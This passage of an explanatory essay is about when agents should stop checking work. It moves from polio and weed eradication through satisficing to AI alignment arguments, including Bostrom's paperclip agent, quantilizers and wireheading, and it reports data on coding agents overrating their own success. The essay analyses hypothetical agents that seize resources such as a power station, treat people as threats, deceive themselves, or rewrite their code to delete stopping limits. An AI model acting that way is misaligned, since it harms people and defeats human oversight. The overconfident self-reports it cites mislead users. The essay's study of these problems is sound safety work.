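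| Damage prevented by finding the plant, in survey costs | Surveys without a sighting before stopping | Chance that the plant is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

A manager who always stopped at 5% would stop too late in the first case and too early in the others. When the damage is 1,000 times greater, the number of surveys increases only fivefold, because each survey without a sighting greatly reduces the remaining risk.

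Regan and colleagues applied their method to a programme against *Helenium amarum*, a weed in the daisy family, and found that its managers had been cautious in deciding when to stop. But the method's reliability depends on estimates of detection and persistence rates. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that these rates are often hard to estimate, and proposes inferring the chance that the species survives from the pattern of past sightings.

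### When has polio gone?

Polio is harder to monitor than a weed because most infections cause no symptoms. In people without immunity, about 1 in 200 infections with type 1 of the virus, 1 in 2,000 with type 2 and 1 in 1,000 with type 3 lead to paralysis (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019, *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*). A country can therefore have hundreds of infections between one paralysed patient and the next.

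Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated poliovirus in a population of 200,000 to estimate how likely it is to be still circulating after a period without cases. In simulations of this kind, researchers take all the case-free periods of a given length and count how often the virus was still circulating. After two years without a case, the probability of silent infections could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years without a case to be 95% certain that the virus had died out locally. Even after five years, the probability that it was still there could be between 0.1% and 1%.

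Health authorities required three years without a case before certifying a region as free of polio. The *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022) says that they based this period on experience with smallpox and had little scientific basis for it, although later modelling suggested that it was about right.

In 2017, Vallejo and colleagues challenged the three-year rule with a model of small, unvaccinated populations. They reported a 22% chance of at least three years between successive cases in a population of 10,000, even if doctors detected every case. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018), in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, rebuilt the model and got much lower figures. Under one set of assumptions, they put the chance of such a gap at about 5%, where Vallejo and colleagues had reported 13%.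 They also objected that Vallejo and colleagues had calculated the chance of a long gap given that the virus is still circulating, whereas a commission deciding whether to certify a region needs the chance that the virus is still circulating given a long gap. Similarly, the error rate of a test for primes is the chance that a composite number passes, which differs from the chance that a number that passed is composite.

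The greater danger seems to come from people the monitoring doesn't reach. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues describe an earlier statistical model which, on its most cautious assumptions, gave a 93% probability that Africa was free of wild polio if no new cases appeared by the end of 2015. In 2016 the virus reappeared in Borno, a Nigerian state where unrest had kept out vaccinators and monitors for several years. One such surprise is consistent with a 93% estimate, but an absence of reports is weak evidence in a place where nobody could look. In simulations by Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, it took almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone if a group was completely isolated and doctors detected only one in ten of its cases.

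In 2022 the commission replaced the fixed three years with a flexible period of at least two years. Its length depends on the quality of monitoring, the risk in groups that monitoring reaches poorly, and genetic evidence about the last chains of infection. A year with no detected virus is therefore stronger evidence that the virus is gone in places where monitoring would very likely have detected it.

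Kalkowska and colleagues explain that the oral polio vaccine contains a live virus that can cause polio in rare cases, so countries have to stop using it to end the disease completely. Waiting for more evidence before stopping means more of these cases and greater expense, but if countries stop too soon, the wild virus could return and be very hard to control. Monitoring after eradication involves a similar choice. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, describe models from 2008 in which continuing to search actively for paralysed patients cut expected cases by 75%, but could cost too much to be worthwhile in the long term.

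For type 1, the only wild type that still causes cases, the wait hasn't begun. The commission judged in its *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) that transmission was highly unlikely to end by the close of 2026, and that certification couldn't come before 2029 in any case. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases in the year to late October, 42 in Afghanistan and 6 in Pakistan.

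### Settling for good enough

Most agents have to decide with limited information and time. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option. Instead, they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. The seller raises the figure if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. The seller doesn't need to know what offers might arrive or how probable each one is.

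George Stigler, also an economist, took the opposite approach in 1961 and treated search as something to optimize. Suppose shops charge between 100 and 200 for the same item, with every price equally likely, and each visit costs 4. The lowest price a buyer can expect is 150 after one visit, 133 after two, 125 after three, 120 after four and 117 after five. The fourth visit saves 5, which is more than it costs, but the fifth saves only about 3.3. A buyer who fixes the number of visits in advance should therefore make four, for an expected total of 136 including the cost of the visits.

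The buyer can do better by deciding after each visit whether to continue. The best rule is then to accept the first price below about 128, which lowers the expected total to about 128. A satisficer also accepts the first option that meets an aspiration level, but here the level comes from optimization. To calculate it, the buyer has to know the range of prices and how likely each one is. Simon thought that people usually lack this knowledge and couldn't do the calculations in most real problems even if they had it.

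A satisficer still has to judge whether an option meets its aspiration level. A machine that accepts any batch with at least 30 good clips has an easier goal than one that needs 32, but either machine can miscount. So besides an aspiration level, a satisficer needs a rule for how carefully to check that an option meets it.

### Deciding how long to think

A machine can check its arithmetic as well as its clips, but this also takes time. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should treat each computation as an action with its own value, equal to the expected improvement in the program's choice minus the loss from the time spent. A chess program with only one legal move should play it at once, since analysis couldn't change the choice. Suppose the machine assigns a 1% probability to having added up its trays wrongly, and a wrong total would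 mean a loss of 100. If adding them again would catch nine out of ten such errors, the second addition is worth 0.9 before subtracting the loss from the time spent.

Calculating these values exactly can take longer than the computation itself. Russell and Wefald therefore used shortcuts, such as valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This works for many problems, but it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose a bad delivery costs 1,000,000, so that the machine needs odds of 99,999:1 before it delivers. With independent errors, one pass brings the odds to only 180:1. The machine would rework the batch whatever the first inspection found, so that inspection has no value by itself. A machine that looked only one step ahead would therefore never start inspecting. But a plan of up to five inspections at 0.5 each, stopping at the first fail, lowers the expected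 cost from 10 to about 3.3.

Using a better method to decide how long to think takes more thought, so the agent has to decide whether that extra thought is worthwhile. That decision takes thought too, and so on without end. This regress could keep an agent from ever acting, whereas Hume's made the merchant less confident at each level.

Simon's approach suggests a simple way to end the regress, which is to follow a rule without first working out whether it is the best one. A person who always checks the door twice doesn't deliberate about a third check. But this doesn't guarantee that the rule is a good one.

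The amount at stake can also limit the regress. The machine can always rework a batch for 10, so inspecting and deliberating can't save it more than 10, however many levels of deliberation it goes through. It can set a budget well below that and rework the batch when the budget runs out. The budget may not be the best one, but a poor choice can't cost the machine more than the budget itself.

The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain assumptions, the regress of deciding how to decide reaches a point where adding another level changes nothing. The idea of an optimal choice for a limited agent can therefore be coherent, but Lipman's result doesn't give the agent a way to find that choice within its limits.

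Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the problem from the agent to its designer. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in its environment. The program doesn't have to prove this or even check it. A designer, or a learning process that tries many rules, can do the long comparison once, and the agent then follows the result.

The rule may no longer suit the machine's conditions if they change. A factory might correctly work out that its machine should deliver after two passes when a bad batch costs 1,000. If that cost rises to 1,000,000 and nobody changes the rule, the machine will still deliver at odds of 3,600:1.

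## Would an agent that can never be certain go on checking forever?

The paperclip machine has no reason to stop inspecting if inspections use up nothing it needs. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a very capable agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether they meet the specification, then acquire more resources for further tests. Each round of tests helps much less than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has no better use for its resources.

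The example supports Bostrom's broader claim that agents with very different goals, even one as small as making 32 paperclips, would seek many of the same things, including resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he repeats the argument with other numbers of paperclips and adds that the machine can never rule out having hallucinated them. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives his name for the result, "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI converts most of the available resources into equipment that serves its goal, at people's expense.

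A second version comes from Disney's film of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page on a website about AI alignment, supposes that the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This looks like a modest task. It concerns a single cauldron, it has a deadline, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score. But the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so by Cromwell's rule its credence that the cauldron is full stays below 1. One more bucket raises the probability slightly. If π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on are plans that take more and more effort, then

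$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots$$

The broomstick prefers each plan to the one before it, so it keeps pouring with all the effort it can exert.

### What the argument assumes

An agent never stops if all of the following are true.

1. It always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Effort costs it nothing, either directly or by delaying something else it wants.
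3. It has no deadline.
4. Some available action always raises the probability that the goal condition holds.
5. That action doesn't carry a larger risk of making the goal fail.

Dropping the second assumption changes the result. Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine, and it can repair a bad batch once an inspection exposes the fault. Its initial credence that the batch is good is 0.9, and each inspection has an independent 95% chance of catching a bad batch. If the batch keeps passing, the machine stops after the following number of inspections.

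| Cost of an inspection, as a share of the value of success | Inspections before stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 9 |
| Nothing | No limit |

An agent would therefore check forever only if checking cost nothing or its cost kept falling. Bostrom argues that the cost of resources could keep falling for an agent with advanced technology. With self-replicating space probes, launching a single one might be enough to gradually settle much of the observable universe. But the cost of checking would have to fall as fast as the benefit, by a factor of about 20 with each inspection in this example. Bostrom accepts that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

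A drawback of checking also has to matter to the agent, or it won't lead the agent to stop. If the machine counts the electricity it uses but not the harm to people whose supply it takes, it will stop only when another inspection isn't worth the electricity. By then it may have done far more harm than good. This is over-verification, which is checking that continues after its drawbacks for anyone affected outweigh its benefit.

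The fourth assumption can fail because an inspection by itself doesn't make success more likely. With a credence of 0.9, the machine has a 0.905 chance of seeing a pass, which would raise its credence to 0.9945, and a 0.095 chance of seeing a fail, which would lower it to 0. Its expected credence after inspecting is still 0.9. Inspecting helps in Bostrom's example only because the machine can repair a bad batch. An agent that has launched a rocket and can no longer influence it has no reason to check the launch again, unless the result would affect some other decision.

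Some doubts, such as the perfect simulation, also can't be tested, so they give the machine nothing to check. Even for ordinary doubts, a real machine may run out of precision. A program that stores the credence as a standard 64-bit number will round it to exactly 1 after twelve passes, and will then calculate no benefit from a thirteenth inspection. This rounding error would stop the checking, but a more carefully written program would avoid it.

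The last assumption fails if checking can do damage. After four passes, a fifth inspection raises the probability of success by about 0.66 in a million. If handling the clips has a one-in-a-million chance of bending one without the machine noticing, the machine should skip the inspection. After ten passes, the batch has about a 1 in 92 trillion chance of being bad. Suppose the machine could then take over a power station to run better tests, with a one-in-a-million chance that people would respond by destroying the clips. That risk is 92 million times as large as the doubt the tests could remove.

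This comparison assumes that people can resist and that leaving them alone is safe for the clips. If the goal requires the clips to survive, the machine might regard people as a threat to them, and Bostrom thinks an agent would often have reason to eliminate potential threats. The machine would have less to defend if the goal required only that 32 good clips be made.

### Telling the machine to be 99% certain

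Asking for less than certainty may not end the checking. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers a machine whose goal is to make its paperclips with some probability p below 1. The machine can't be fully certain that it is p certain, so it seems to need to check its own credence, then check that check, and so on, in a regress that resembles Hume's.

The machine can stop once it is p certain, without having to know that it is. A thermostat turns off the heating when its sensor reaches 20 degrees, without first establishing what the sensor reads. A program can compare its stored credence with 0.99 and stop when the credence is higher. One commenter adds that a programmer could build a Bayesian agent that is certain of its own credences, even though uncertain about the world. Neither answer makes the credence accurate. A machine with a camera that has been knocked out of position could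 exceed 0.99 and stop even though all its clips were too long.

The machine's behavior depends on whether the 0.99 is part of its decision rule or its utility function. If its decision rule is "stop when your credence exceeds 0.99", it stops after one pass, with a credence of 0.9945. If instead its utility is 1 for as long as its credence exceeds 0.99, it has a reason to keep its credence from falling. A second inspection would have about a 0.5% chance of a fail, which would lower the credence to 0, so the machine would do better not to inspect again. A comment on a post about satisficing describes a similar agent, which must never let its expected utility fall below a target. Once it had reached the target, it would blind itself or switch itself off, since new information could lower its expected utility below the target and could not benefit it.

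Such a machine could also raise its credence without improving the clips. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that an agent can program to replace its observations of its surroundings with any others. They ask which of four kinds of ideal learning agent would use the box.

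A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn much about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

The remaining agent, which seeks a goal, also uses the box. Ring and Orseau define its utility by its observations alone, so it succeeds when it has observed the right things. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose making the clips takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three. If the box works, faking them is 2⁷, or 128, times as valuable, so the agent should try the box once its credence that the box works is above 1/128.

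A machine whose utility depends on the clips themselves would gain nothing by faking a picture of them. If its utility depends on its credence instead, it has an incentive to deceive itself, but faking the picture won't work if it remembers doing so. The fake picture is equally likely whether the batch is good or bad, so conditionalizing on it leaves the credence unchanged. The machine would also have to erase the memory, or else edit the stored credence directly. Putting the threshold in the decision rule removes this incentive, because the machine then gets no reward for having a high credence.

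A stopping rule may not last in a machine that otherwise maximises expected utility and can rewrite its own code. Another commenter on the puzzle notes that the rule would sometimes make such a machine stop when continuing would do slightly better. The machine would therefore have a reason to delete the rule before it takes effect.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Satisficing may be a better remedy if it governs all of the machine's choices. The broomstick's utility function already treats every outcome as either satisfactory or not, but the broomstick still maximises the probability of a satisfactory one. Arbital suggests letting it accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A more laborious policy would then no longer count as better, so the broomstick could choose a policy that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and stop.

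It wouldn't count as worse either. Flooding the workshop also gives at least a 0.95 probability that the cauldron is full, so this rule permits it. Arbital acknowledges that its rule doesn't forbid excessive effort or side effects, and warns that part of the system might have an unlimited aim of its own, such as making its memory as efficient as possible.

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to improve itself might become a maximiser. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer with the same utility function. So a satisficer that could meet its target by following some complicated strategy could also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. This may be the simpler option for an agent that can easily edit its code.

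A commenter gave an example in which self-modification is the only way to meet the target. Sally is a satisficer who accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected value to 9 and meet her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

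If Sally chose a complete policy before the toss and kept to it, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, because her policy could include refusing the 9. Armstrong takes this to mean that she would already be acting like a maximiser. But she has to maximise only because her target equals the most she can expect. If it were 8.5, accepting the 9 would also be good enough. A designer can therefore avoid forcing a satisficer over policies to maximise by setting its target below the most it can expect.

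Armstrong's general argument shows that a satisficer may find it acceptable to become a maximiser, not that it would want to. When several policies are good enough, its behaviour depends on how it chooses among them. Preferring the one that takes the least effort would rule out flooding the workshop, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this is safe. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant, which might be the laziest option available. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter answer in the same supplement, concludes that satisficing AIs are not "a stable equilibrium".

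A commenter on the termination puzzle proposes penalizing the machine for the resources it uses, including those used by any agents it creates to act on its behalf. That would deal with the servant, provided the machine could tell which later events were the servant's work. The electricity used by a copy of the machine is easy to count, but it is harder to know what to count if the machine has persuaded a person to build something.

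Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could make an AI reliably lazy. They accept that developers could train a system to talk like a lazy person, or penalise it in practice problems for doing too much. But they expect the effect would be superficial and would fail as the system became more capable and began to modify itself. They believe it is simpler to plan by pushing the world in some direction than to push it only a little, avoid too much effort and never build anything that pushes harder. They also think companies have little incentive to try, since lazy systems are less profitable.

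The commercial argument seems weaker for over-verification than for laziness in general. Customers want a system that works hard on an unfinished job, but they wouldn't want to pay for a thousand tests of one that is almost certainly finished. This gives developers a reason to train systems to stop at a sensible point. It is harder to say whether that training would still work in far more capable systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is mainly about.

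### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a form of satisficing that reduces the chance of extreme plans without anyone having to list them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person given the same task would be to take that action.

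1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones, until their combined base probability is some fraction q, such as 0.1.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from the top 10% of what a person might do. With q = 1 it only imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions a person might take.

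The method limits how much harm the agent can be expected to do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a. Because the agent keeps only a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, its own probability P(a) of taking that action is at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

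$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 would flood the workshop to make sure the cauldron was full. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so with probability at most 1 in 10,000, while a broomstick that maximised the probability of a full cauldron would certainly do so. No method with the same guarantee has higher expected utility, because a quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as that guarantee allows.

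The objection about lazy agents and their servants is also weaker against quantilizers. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer whose base distribution is drawn from human behaviour is unlikely to do it if people rarely would. If people routinely gave their chores to maximising machines, the quantilizer might do the same.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and deciding whether to check again is a repeated game. Suppose that a person who finishes a batch checks it again 10% of the time, and after each extra check has the same 10% chance of checking once more. For the agent, checking carries no penalty and slightly raises the probability of success. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides afresh each time therefore ranks "check again" first. That action has a base probability of exactly 0.1, so it fills the whole top 10%, and the agent chooses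 it every time and never stops.

If the agent instead quantilizes once, over complete policies, it ranks them by how many extra checks they include. A person makes at least one extra check 10% of the time, so the policies with extra checks make up the top 10%. The agent picks one of these at random and makes about 1.11 extra checks on average, which is ten times the person's average of 0.11 and exactly at the limit. Quantilizing each check separately loses this protection because the limits multiply. Over 20 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer could make some sequences of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as a person would.

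Quantilizers have another weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. When people take such actions, the benefits might balance the harms, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 10 without multiplying the benefits and still be within its limit.

### Goals with a deadline

Some goals seem to make it irrational to gather resources, without any change to how the agent chooses. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the milk, so the agent should go straight to the store.

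That describes what the agent does before the milk arrives. Once it has handed over the carton, it still can't be certain that it did so, or that the carton contained milk. The sooner it finds a mistake, the sooner it can go back to the shop and get you your milk. An agent with no other goals and nothing to lose by checking therefore has a reason to keep checking forever. "As soon as possible" determines what it does first but doesn't limit what it does afterwards. The agent's trip to the shop still shows what Gallow needs it to show, which is only that some goals don't favour gathering resources in some decisions.

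"Bring the milk within ten minutes" is a safer instruction. After ten minutes, nothing the agent does can affect whether the milk arrived on time. Checking could reveal a failure but couldn't correct it, so it has no value to an agent whose only goal is to bring the milk on time.

A deadline limits how long the agent works, but not how hard. Arbital's broomstick has until 1 pm and still floods the workshop, because until then every extra bucket helps. A short deadline makes this less dangerous, since building factories or better computers takes time. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil among possible ways to avoid infrastructure profusion.

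The agent could also be wrong about the time. If its clock reads 1.05 pm, it should still give some small probability to the clock being fast. If effort carries no penalty, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the deadline hasn't passed would justify pouring another bucket. A deadline therefore works best with a penalty for effort. The penalty can be tiny, as long as it outweighs the expected benefit of pouring another bucket in case the clock is wrong.

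Many useful jobs repeat. For example, a machine may have to make 32 clips every day instead of just once. Endlessly checking Monday's batch would then delay Tuesday's, and any attempt to seize resources might provoke people into shutting the factory down, so the machine has reasons to move on. But it also has future batches to make, so it may care more about staying in operation than a machine with only one batch to make.

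One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argues that anyone who could specify "ten paperclips" for a machine could specify this too. That seems too optimistic, since "as usual" is much vaguer than "ten". But even a rough version would help, because it would rule out taking over a power station to recount the clips and limit the machine to checks that nobody else would mind.

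### How much of this applies to real agents?

People rarely count 32 paperclips forever, and one reason is that recounting takes time they want for sleep, earning money or company. Bostrom allows for this, since his agent keeps testing only while no alternative has a higher expected utility. But having several goals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A machine whose goals are 32 clips, a clean bench and a full tank will at some point seem to have achieved all three, and can then spend its time checking them. A person stops because they have wants that compete with checking and never run out, such as a preference for rest.

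Gallow also challenges the assumption that effort doesn't matter to an agent. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence would give up very little by acquiring resources. Gallow answers that how much an agent gives up depends on what it wants, so this is an assumption about the agent's desires. If a superintelligence could want anything at all, as Bostrom holds, we can't assume that it wouldn't mind the effort.

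Gallow also asks which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were picked at random. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources, but he does find a tendency to leave less to chance. The paperclip machine does something similar when it tests its clips again.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that a catastrophe would require much more than an incentive to gain power. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, one would have to show that it cares little enough about the consequences to accept them for its goal. The paperclip machine would have to accept them to remove a doubt of 1 in 92 trillion. Bostrom builds this indifference into his example by giving the machine only one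 goal.

Thorstad also questions whether AI systems would maximise anything. Developers may reward a system during training for scoring well on some measure, but the system doesn't have to adopt that measure as its goal. It may learn a complicated set of internal processes that happen to score well. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such systems will optimise any function internally. If the systems don't, the first assumption of Bostrom's argument fails, and we have to observe when they stop instead of deducing it from a utility function.

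He and others also complain that such arguments describe agents that are both very wise and very foolish. The machine is clever enough to take over a power station, yet it doesn't respond to the obvious fact that its user wanted only a box of clips. *Superintelligence 12* gives the standard reply that the machine may understand what the user meant, but its goal is to do what the programmers specified. That is a good reply if somebody has written an explicit goal into the machine, but it is less convincing for a system that learned its behaviour from examples of people doing what others meant.

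The paperclip machine in Bostrom's argument has no urge to dominate. It would take the power station only because more testing slightly raises the probability that it has 32 good clips. So Bostrom's argument isn't affected by the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that fears of AI takeover project a male urge to dominate onto intelligence, when being clever isn't the same as wanting power.

Critics also cite large language models as evidence against MIRI, which used the cauldron to explain why AI could be hard to control. These models can carry out many everyday tasks without trying to take over the world. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares who helped write up the example replies that it illustrated a gap in the theory of rational agents and was never a prediction that robots would struggle to fill buckets. Although filling a bucket seems simple, nobody could write down a simple formal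 description of an optimiser that would reliably do it, stop and cause no major side effects. MIRI hoped that someone would find the problem annoyingly easy and come back with the equations.

The critics answer that MIRI's claims were about general-purpose AI, and that a capable language model roughly fits that description. If so, its ordinary behaviour is some evidence that people can direct such systems to do limited tasks. The theoretical gap remains, because developers got this behaviour through training and still can't write down a rule that would make an arbitrarily capable optimiser stop at the right time.

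## How well do people and AI systems judge that a task is done?

An agent can follow a sensible stopping rule and still stop at the wrong time, because the rule depends on the agent's credence that the task is done, which may be too high or too low. Psychologists have measured how repeated checking affects people's confidence, and AI researchers have compared agents' confidence in their work with how often it succeeds.

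### Checking a stove twenty times

Some people check far more than they need to. About 80% of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) check things repeatedly, and they usually say they do it to reduce uncertainty, for example about whether they shut the door. Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, tested whether checking reduces uncertainty.

Healthy volunteers used a mouse to operate a virtual gas stove with six rings. In each trial they turned on three rings, turned them off again and checked that they were off. After the first trial, they reported which rings they had checked. They also rated how confident they were in that memory, and how vivid and detailed it was. Half of them then repeated the task about 20 times with different combinations of rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, everyone operated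 the stove once more and answered the same questions.

Both groups remembered the rings about as accurately as before. But the people who had kept checking the stove now had much fainter memories of their last check and were less confident in them, while the light-bulb group showed no such change. The first two experiments had 39 and 40 participants. Van den Hout and Kindt got the same result in a third, with 40 more, where they left out the first memory test in case it had led the light-bulb group to expect a second one.

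*Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault, 2006) found the same fall in confidence when 50 students used either a real kitchen stove or a real tap. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 experiments and found that checking the same kind of object lowered confidence by about 0.89 standard deviations and accuracy by about 0.34, compared with checking an unrelated object. A later analysis of 29 studies, *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking* (Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi, 2023), estimated the two effects at 0.87 and 0.21. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

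Van den Hout and Kindt propose that repetition makes checking automatic, so people take in less of what they see and remember it less vividly. In a new experiment with 88 students, van den Hout and colleagues found that the checks did become faster, mostly over the first ten trials. They also recorded what the students did. In each group, 78% to 94% correctly remembered which rings or bulbs the instructions had named, but only 41% to 46% had followed those instructions exactly. Earlier experiments had compared people's memories only with the instructions, so they would have missed cases where someone remembered the instructions correctly but was wrong to think they had completed the task.

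Burns, Dalterio and colleagues (2020), in *Not all checking decreases memory confidence*, doubt that checking itself lowers confidence in memory. In their five experiments, confidence fell over repeated trials even when volunteers turned the rings on and off without checking them. Adding more checks within each trial didn't lower confidence. They suggest that people confuse the last trial with the many similar ones before it.

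If so, the stove experiments are a poor model of the paperclip machine's repeated inspections. The machine keeps inspecting the same batch, so each inspection adds evidence about it. A volunteer on the twentieth trial checks a new combination of rings, and the earlier checks give no information about it. The extra checks that Burns and colleagues added within a trial are a closer match, and they did no harm. However, volunteers made those checks in immediate succession, unlike someone who goes back to the stove every hour.

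The experiments also measure confidence in a memory. *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception* (Dek, van den Hout and colleagues, 2010) found that repeated checking didn't make people distrust what they were seeing. The doubt comes later, when they can no longer look at the stove and must rely on memory. It may also be temporary, since *Check, check, double check* (Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues, 2016), which used a real stove, found that confidence recovered between sessions.

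While the doubt lasts, it may lead to more checking. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment that lowered people's confidence in their memories. They then felt more doubt and stronger urges to check. More accurate memories don't necessarily make people more confident. In *Attentional Focus During Repeated Checking Influences Memory But Not Metamemory*, Ashbaugh and Radomsky had 130 students check a real stove 30 times. Those who paid attention to the room as well as the stove remembered more accurately but were no more confident.

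Checking can therefore make someone sure only for a moment. The volunteers' confidence fell much more than their evidence weakened, since their memories stayed nearly as accurate. A written note or a photograph of the stove would preserve the result of a check without relying on a vivid memory of it.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's credences can be poorly calibrated or poor at discrimination. An agent is calibrated if 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). Discrimination is the ability to give higher credences to true claims than to false ones.

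An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between good and bad work, or the reverse. If nine in ten batches are good, a machine that reports 0.9 for every batch is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which batches to rework. A machine that reports 0.99 for every good batch and 0.98 for every bad one discriminates perfectly, but it is far too confident about the bad ones, and would deliver them all if its threshold for delivery were 0.975.

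Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Can coding agents predict their own success?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in AI coding agents. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. Agents built on three AI models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

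Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In one version of this last stage, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. It could read files but not run the tests that determined success.

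| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts that succeeded** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After the work, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was more than twice its actual success rate. A sample of 100 tasks is large enough to establish this. Gemini, for example, succeeded on 22 of 100 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 31% for its success rate, far below its average estimate of 77%.

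Calibration is a different problem from whether certainty is possible, since an agent could be perfectly calibrated without ever being certain of anything. Cromwell's rule would forbid an agent to report a credence of 1 that its patch is correct, but lowering every such report to 0.9999 would hardly change an average credence of 77%.

The estimates made during the work look more cautious. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the drop gave little indication of which attempts were going wrong.

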